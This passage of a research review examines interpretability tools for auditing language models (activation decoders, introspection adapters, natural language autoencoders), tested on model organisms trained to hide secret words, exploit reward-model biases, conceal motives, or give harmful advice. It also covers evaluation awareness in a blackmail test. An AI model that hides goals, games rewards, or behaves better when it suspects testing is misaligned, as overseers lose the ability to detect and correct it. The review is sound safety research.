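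A grader model scored these conclusions from 1 to 5. A 2 requires identifying roughly the right topic, such as medicine, and higher scores generally require noticing that something is wrong. With the decoder, the agent averaged about 2, the same as with an earlier method that interprets activation differences and slightly more than agents that could only talk to the models.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a score of 2 was close to the maximum, because only one of the six models, the Qwen model trained on financial advice, was broadly misaligned. It gave misaligned answers to 18% of general questions. The argument seems too generous, because the team also reports that the models still misbehaved within their narrow topics, and an answer earns a 4 if it identifies the topic and states that something about it is unsafe. An agent that discovered the bad medical advice could have earned that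 score. The test shows that the decoder can identify a fine-tune's topic, but gives little reason to think it can recognise misalignment.

### Unusually readable traces

The most important objection to all these tests is that narrow fine-tuning may make a secret unusually easy to read. If a model trains only on a guessing game about the moon, a trace of "moon" may appear in its activations whatever the prompt is about. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Minder and colleagues (2025) found such traces in activation differences, often strongest in the first few tokens of a text. A goal acquired gradually in ordinary training, alongside thousands of other things, might leave a much fainter trace.

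Researchers try to prevent this by mixing ordinary chat into the fine-tuning data, so that the model also learns when the secret is irrelevant. Chat made up 90% of the data for the guessing-game and gender models, and half for the misaligned ones. *Introspection Adapters* describes further precautions. In one category, only 6–15% of a model's examples show its habit, and the researchers removed replies that mention the habit explicitly. They also trained models with triggers to respond normally to false triggers.

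Mixing chat data into the fine-tuning set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned some of their word-hiding models on half game data and half chat. While these models were giving clues, the average change that fine-tuning had made to their activations still pointed strongly towards the hidden word. In Karvonen and colleagues' misaligned models, both methods could still identify the topic of the fine-tuning when the prompt was a request for a joke.

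Mixing also weakens the trait the model is supposed to have. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the lack of broad misalignment in five of their six models to the added chat. A researcher therefore has to choose between a model with a strong trait that may be too easy to read and a more realistic model that may hardly have the trait.

The size of the effect on decoders is uncertain. Bersia and Gaintseva used targets trained only on the guessing game, and their best decoder named the hidden word far more often than Karvonen and colleagues' decoder did with targets trained mostly on chat. But the two studies also used different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports poor results for decoders on ordinary models, which fits the objection. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test models are simpler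 than real ones, whose training changes many behaviours at once.

### What a fine-tuned model actually holds

The researcher knows exactly what a model was trained on, but the label describes the model itself and is false if the model didn't learn what it was taught. Even when Goel and colleagues supplied the secret code, their models often failed to bring up the topic. Some models in *Introspection Adapters* never showed their rare behaviour in tests, so their labels describe something nobody has observed. Leaving those models out made no significant difference to the adapters, which suggests that a few such false labels do little harm.

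A researcher can check many facts and habits through behaviour. A model that gives good clues to "moon" must have some representation of the moon, even if it won't output the word. Triggers and passwords are especially useful. If a model solves mathematics problems only when given a password, the researcher can confirm the ability at any time, while an auditor without the password can't see it. This solves a problem with SynthSys, the dataset about users, whose behavioural check removed every belief that didn't show in the replies.

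Goals are harder to check. Someone who trains a model on bad medical advice might label it "wants to harm patients", but the model could have learned only to write bad medical advice. Testing the model in new situations helps, since a real goal should affect its choices there too. If the model doesn't pursue the goal outside the training topic, the researcher should use a narrower label, such as "gives unsafe medical advice". Uncertainty about the label also makes results harder to interpret. For a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases, an adapter's descriptions included 16 of 52 habits but never the overall aim. The adapter may have missed the aim, or the model may have learned only the habits.

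Errors in these labels tend to go in the opposite direction from errors in testimony. If a researcher trains a model to be malicious and the training fails, the label wrongly describes a harmless model as malicious. A decoder trained on many such labels will report malice too often, rather than match the target's account too closely. This may contribute to the adapters' false alarms, though *Introspection Adapters* doesn't test that explanation. Too many false alarms would make a decoder useless, but they wouldn't make its agreement with the target circular.

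### Blind spots for particular concepts

Bersia and Gaintseva's decoders were worse at naming the hidden word when they were trained on activations from the model under audit. The problem was tied to the word rather than the model. On a target built to hide both "leaf" and "moon", a decoder trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while a decoder trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

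The failure arises in the decoder's later layers, where the hidden word ranks far lower among possible outputs than it does in an ordinary decoder. In the early layers, it ranks about the same in both. When the researchers removed the changes that training had made to layers 18–23, the word regained much of its probability. The affected decoders often gave a wrong word with high confidence, so an auditor couldn't detect the failure from the decoder's uncertainty.

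The training labels would rarely have included the hidden word, so the blind spot is a reason for caution about pairing a model organism's activations with labels that don't mention its secret. It is not an argument against labels that state the secret. Adding labels that name the secrets of many different models might prevent the problem, but Bersia and Gaintseva didn't test this. They studied only one model family and five words, and the effect was much smaller in models that had learned to refuse all questions about the hidden word.

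*Introspection Adapters* reports a similar pattern using a different method. When a model acquired a hidden behaviour after the adapter's training, the adapter described it correctly in 22–26% of answers. When the behaviour was already present in the original model, and so in every model the adapter trained on, the rate fell to 8–10%, still above the 0% without an adapter.

Developers face this situation if a model already has a hidden goal when they start training a decoder for it. They can take the training activations from an earlier version of the model, as Karvonen and colleagues did. This works for goals that appeared between the two versions, but not for goals the earlier version already had.

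### Training the target to stay readable

A researcher can also leave the decoder alone and train the target to keep certain information easy to read. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, does this by adding a second term to the target's ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, where $\theta$ is the target's weights. In the second term, simple classifiers with weights $\phi$ predict a known fact $y$ from the target's activation $h(\theta)$, and $w$ sets how much this term counts. Training adjusts the target as well as the classifiers, so the target learns to represent $y$ in a form that a simple classifier can read.

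The labels $y$ come from outside the model. In Dingeto's artificial setting, each text is a template with blanks, and $y$ records the word that fills each blank. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, $y$ records which of a chosen set of words occur in the text. Neither set of labels uses the target model's statements about itself, so both are as free of self-report as labels from the input text.

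Dingeto measured success with new classifiers trained afterwards, because the original classifiers and the target could adapt to each other. In the artificial setting, the new classifiers read the chosen facts perfectly, and the target's ordinary text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001. On Pythia with 64 chosen words, new classifiers reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 on a model without the extra training. The loss rose by an average of 0.010, which was too small to distinguish from zero in three runs.

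These checks revealed a failure that the training loss did not show. Most of the 512 chosen words are absent from any given text, so the original classifiers achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent", and the target learned nothing useful. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed the problem.

Information that can be read from a model's activations doesn't always appear in a decoder's output. New decoders trained on the artificial models stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, but on Pythia only 44–46% of their statements about the chosen content were true. The classifiers may be more useful for checking what a decoder writes. Dingeto reports a test in which an adversary edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping their reconstruction score high. A classifier reading the activations still identified the lies with an AUC of 0.95, but performed at chance without the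 extra training.

The experiments cover only words in a text, which an auditor could read anyway. To make a goal readable in the same way, a researcher would need to know the goal's true value in every training example. Model organisms could supply these values, but nobody has them for an ordinary model whose goals are in question. The second term also requires only that a classifier can find the information, not that the target uses that readable copy when it acts. A model could therefore represent a fact accurately in one place and base its behaviour on something else.

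## Reconstruction as a substitute for labels

Every source of labels requires somebody to know a fact about the target, and nobody knows the goals of an ordinary model. Reconstruction seems to avoid this requirement, because it scores a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their version a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed form, here a short English text.

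Slava Chalnev independently developed almost the same method. His decoder's descriptions were often plausible, but he considered most of them guesses about the surrounding text rather than good descriptions of the activation.

### Two models and one error

The pair consists of a decoder and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the target. The decoder receives a single activation in place of a token's vector and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned transformation turns its vector at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

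$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_\phi(\cdot \mid \mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R_\theta(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $D_\phi$ is the decoder with weights $\phi$, $z$ is a description it writes, and $R_\theta(z)$ is the estimate from the reconstructor with weights $\theta$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

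$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor's estimates are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), each has a squared error of 0.13, so the FVE is 1 − 0.13/0.5, or 0.74. The FVE would be 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

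The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from the description. The decoder samples its words, and the error can't be traced back through that sampling, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the publicly released versions, the decoder writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is based on the negative of its squared reconstruction error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, training makes the first more probable and the third less. Every batch updates both models, each with the other held fixed.

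This loss does not require readable English. In some early runs, the decoder's output became garbled while the FVE went up, because the reconstructor had learned to interpret the garbled text.

### The warm start

To keep the descriptions readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on labels, in a stage called a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe each text up to the cut. The decoder learned to produce this description from the activation on the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and training on reconstruction raised it to 0.6–0.8. During this second stage, a penalty kept the decoder's word choices close to what they were after the warm start.

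The labels were guesses about a model's internal processing. The prompt asked Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and told it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so, like the annotators behind LatentQA, it had no access to the target's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases.

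The target's self-report has little chance of entering these labels. About 95% of the text resembled the web pages and documents used in pretraining, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. The team preferred pretraining-like text partly because it contains no assistant persona for Opus 4.5 to second-guess. However, the targets were also Claude models, so if Anthropic's training gave them and the annotator the same picture of how language models think, that picture could enter the descriptions.

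### Experiments with altered labels

If reconstruction corrects any flaws in the first labels, the labels' origin hardly matters. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested this by repeating the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B with different labels from Claude.

In the first experiment, the researchers ended every label with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the decoder added the sentence to every description, but it disappeared completely within 100 steps of reconstruction training, about an eighth of the run. The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the labels themselves, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. The share of descriptions that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't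 help the reconstructor take up space that more useful words could fill.

In the third experiment, Claude had to write labels that were related to the text but false. One label for an advertisement about Latin American textile art placed the craft's origin in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Once training was done, another Claude model split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and scored each for accuracy.

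| | Ordinary labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The researchers call claims that fit the text "plausible", because nobody knows which claims correctly describe the model's computation. Reconstruction training nearly closed the gap in FVE between the two decoders, but the one that started from false labels ended up about a tenth as accurate as the ordinary one. The training also made the ordinary decoder less accurate than it had been after the warm start.

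One likely reason is that a small true part of each description carries most of the information. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. A decoder trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary label, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims may also be informative if they vary systematically with the text. If the decoder always writes "Portuguese fishing villages" when the text is about Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for.

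The researchers used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's version of the experiment. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are considerably better, with 64% of claims about a text's general theme judged accurate, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. The judges and texts differed, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But the FVE for Opus 4.6 was 0.61, lower than for either Qwen decoder, so a higher FVE doesn't imply more accurate descriptions.

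The Carthage experiments offer limited reassurance about self-report. The sentence was easy to remove because it was the same for every activation. But a decoder might attribute a kind motive to the target whenever the target is polite. That claim varies with the activation and helps the reconstructor infer that the text is polite, so reconstruction training rewards keeping it whether or not the motive is real.

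### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining its role. Suppose a decoder writes that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the decoder could omit the motive or give a false one without making the reconstruction worse. An experimenter could tell these descriptions apart by altering the activation, because only the correct one predicts how the model's replies would change.

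Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference on a publicly released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, he ran the decoder's description of an activation and eight alternative descriptions through the reconstructor, then compared the resulting estimates with the real activation. When the alternatives described other conversations, the original gave the closer estimate in all 320 comparisons. When they were copies of the original with one claim changed, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it did so in only 60.2%, and the margin of error includes the 50% expected from guessing.

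The geometry of the error explains why one false word costs so little. The reconstructor's estimate was already about 22° away from the true activation. Changing one word moved the estimate by about 1.6°, almost at a right angle to the existing error. For a shift at exactly a right angle, the new error $\theta'$ follows from the old error $\theta$ and the shift $\delta$:

$$\cos\theta' = \cos\theta\,\cos\delta$$

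With $\theta = 22°$ and $\delta = 1.6°$, the error grows only to about 22.06°. Denamganaï measured the same average increase, 0.06°, for descriptions with one changed claim. Lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78°, so the reward penalised a paraphrase about thirty times as much as a false claim.

These results depend on the assumption, which Denamganaï states, that the decoder's original description is true. The MATS results make that doubtful for this model. If the conversation was about neither trademarks nor copyright, the edit only replaced one false claim with another, and there was no reason for the original to score better. The near-chance score may therefore partly reflect poor descriptions, though that would not count in the method's favour. The test also covered only claims about the conversation, and results for claims about the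 target's plans or motives might be better or worse.

There is some evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions for Opus 4.6 and found that deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that this order is expected if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the topic, and truth helps only because true claims tend to be closest. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat throughout Anthropic's training, although a reward that effectively penalised falsehood should have reduced it.

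The descriptions seem to carry their information mostly in their ordinary meaning rather than in a secret code between the two models, but much of that meaning is false. In Anthropic's tests, translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them lowered the FVE only slightly, and Denamganaï found that rewording by another model usually did little damage.

Denamganaï suggests adding a training term that rewards descriptions for distinguishing true accounts from false ones. Somebody would then have to supply accounts known to be true or false, which would bring back the need for labels.

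### Checking descriptions by other means

Because the training doesn't ensure that descriptions are true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating them as hypotheses, paying more attention to general themes than to details, and confirming them independently. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

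They also tested whether descriptions refer to something that affects the target's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the target's activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, as intended. The model had evidently represented a planned rhyme at the line break.

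### Evaluation awareness

Researchers cannot check some of the most important claims against training data or later behaviour. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. They can count the replies in which the model mentions a test, but they have no label for a suspicion that the model does not state.

In one Anthropic test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model could blackmail him but doesn't. In one such transcript, the model never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the decoder's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

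Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such descriptions into a measurement. They decoded activations from 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if at least one description referred to an evaluation. Since they couldn't observe the model's belief, they changed conditions that should affect it, in three ways:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 programming conversations from ordinary use, the measure flagged two.
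- **Steering.** They computed a vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite test questions as ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. On eleven evaluations, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within the noise.

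The measure moved in the expected direction each time, so the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that this difference need not be a belief that the model is being tested. The model could represent only that a prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark, and all three manipulations would affect that representation too.

Two details support the objection. Both of the flagged programming conversations were about designing evaluations, so the decoder had probably picked up the topic. The steering vector also came from a prompt about testing, and a decoder that accurately reads the concept of a test would mention it whether or not the target model believed it was being tested. A better experiment would separate the topic from the belief, for example by comparing a conversation in which a real user pastes in a benchmark question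 with an evaluation disguised as ordinary work. Researchers would still need to establish what the target model believed in each case, perhaps from changes in its behaviour.

The percentages mean little, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false alarm in one of every thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model mentioned a test, probably because the 50 sampled tokens seldom fell on the relevant words. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement showed no sign of it. Decoding every token would avoid the sampling problem, but it is impractical for long transcripts because each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

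### Auditing a model that exploits reward-model biases

A model organism provides a known answer. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The model first learned from invented documents about an Oxford paper that supposedly listed 52 of these biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

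Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various tools and asked it to find the root cause of the target model's odd habits. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the target had learned that these habits matched documented reward-model biases. The agent could do this with only the decoder and the ability to talk to the target, whereas the team had not reliably seen success with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". A sparse autoencoder trained on similarly general data revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

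The reconstruction training used only general text and none of the invented documents, so no label could have taught the decoder about the Oxford paper. But several details qualify the result:

- The researchers used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this same model had located the relevant feature. Decoders trained two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
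- The decoder didn't help the agent find significantly more of the habits. It raised the success rate when the agent could search all of the target's training data, but gave no benefit when the agent could search only the first-stage documents, where it often found the Oxford paper almost immediately.
- The team revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This seems reasonable, but it makes comparison with earlier audits difficult.

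It is also unclear where the decoder got this knowledge. It started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held knowledge of the Oxford paper. It may have read the connection between chocolate and reward models from the target's activation, or it may have read only the chocolate and supplied the connection from memory. A useful control would be to give the same decoder activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the decoder would have revealed something true about the audited model, but through a kind of uninhibited self-report rather than by reading its activations.

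### Can the decoder be honest when the target is not?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the decoder may report honestly even if the target would lie, because its reward depends on how fully it encodes the activation. The decoder indeed gets no reward for making the target look good. The audit also offers some support, at least in the case it examined. The target had been trained to hide its motive, and the decoder started as a copy of the target, but the decoder generally mentioned the motive more often as reconstruction training went on.

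But disclosure increases the reward only in proportion to how much it improves the reconstruction. If a hidden goal accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out lowers FVE by at most about 0.01. A decoder with an FVE of 0.7 already leaves thirty times as much variance unexplained. The penalty for departing from the warm start could outweigh this gain, particularly if hidden goals never appeared in the warm-start labels.

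Another weakness is that the reconstructor is also a copy of the target. Suppose the target's early layers turn "a recipe with chocolate" into a representation of "this will please the reward model". The reconstructor contains the same layers, so it may produce that representation from a description that mentions only the recipe. The decoder could then omit the motive without making the reconstruction worse, because the reconstructor would fill it in. This could happen without any intention to deceive, and the FVE wouldn't reveal it. The audit shows that descriptions can include the motive, but not how often a decoder leaves one out.

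Starting both models from a different network would remove this shared knowledge. The usual objection is that a copy of the target decodes its activations better. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* provides some evidence against this objection. Its compact model, based on Qwen3-4B and trained to recover text from larger models' activations, did better than decoders matched to those models. However, recovering text is easier than describing a motive.

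Decoders trained this way have an advantage over those that answer questions. An auditor who asks whether the target thinks the user is Russian has already suggested an answer, whereas a natural language autoencoder receives the same general instruction every time, so if it mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence. It also receives only one activation, not the whole conversation, so it may be less able than the target to draw new conclusions. But it is still a language model and can add its own inferences.

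### Adding labelled questions

Reconstruction could also prepare a decoder for training on labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned versions of their Opus 4.6 decoder from four stages of training on the LatentQA dataset so that they would answer questions. All four did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 fine-tuned directly on LatentQA.

More reconstruction training didn't consistently help, and the version with only the warm start sometimes beat later ones, so much of the benefit may come from Claude's summaries. Decoders first trained on context prediction were often as good and took less compute to train. After two or three million context-prediction examples, though, they tried to reproduce the text on one test instead of answering the question.

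The fine-tuned decoders still gave fabricated answers. One, when asked about a request for help bypassing an electronic lock, gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such errors harder to recognise than those in unprompted descriptions, because the decoder can base a plausible answer on the question. Scores also changed by up to 10% when they reworded a question.

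### Describing what fine-tuning changed

If a round of training gave a model a hidden goal, the difference between its activations before and after that training should reflect the goal. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether the released decoders, which were trained only on single activations, can describe such differences.

The first experiment used word analogies. The researchers took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the decoder wrote "queen". Across four models and about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions contained the right word 80–87% of the time at the best token position and almost never contained the subtracted word. The decoders can evidently decode sums and differences of activations, at least for single words.

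Decoders also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of their targets. For Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models, the FVE changed little or rose. For Llama 3.3, it fell by about 0.31 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. The original decoder became unusable on a Qwen model that had extensive further training on code. A developer could therefore train a decoder before a short round of fine-tuning, but would need to check how far the activations had moved before reusing it.

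The researchers then took models trained to hide a secret word and subtracted each original model's activations from theirs. From these differences, the decoders named the word for most of the models, often at tokens before the user's message. The activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so the secret can't have come from the prompt. Some hits were spurious, because the decoders mentioned "book" for nearly every model, including those hiding other words.

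The method did less well on three Qwen models trained on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice. A grader scored an agent's conclusions from 1 to 5, as in Karvonen and colleagues' test of such models.

| Information available to the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| An earlier method for activation differences | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Conversation with the models only | 1.80 |

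The descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring mentions of genre for the main finding. The descriptions probably opened this way because the warm-start prompt suggested genre and style as features to mention, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that the style of Claude's summaries persisted throughout training. The warm-start labels can affect an audit by determining what a description mentions first, even when nothing in it is false.

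To adapt the decoders to differences, the researchers continued the reinforcement learning with an extra reward:

$$r = r_{\text{rec}} + \alpha\, m(z, t)$$

Here $r_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual reconstruction reward, $m(z,t)$ is 1 if the description $z$ contains the correct word $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The word $t$ is a label. For the analogies, the label comes from a standard list, and for the secret-keeping models, it is the word that researchers trained them to hide, so neither label depends on self-report.

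After training on six secret-keeping models and a set of analogies, the Qwen decoder named the secret in seven new models 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. It rarely named other models' words, so it hadn't just learned to list likely secrets. The smaller Gemma decoder improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen decoder also became less likely to use words such as "hint" or "secret", which indicate that the target is concealing something. The bonus rewarded naming the hidden word but not mentioning the concealment, which an auditor may care about more.
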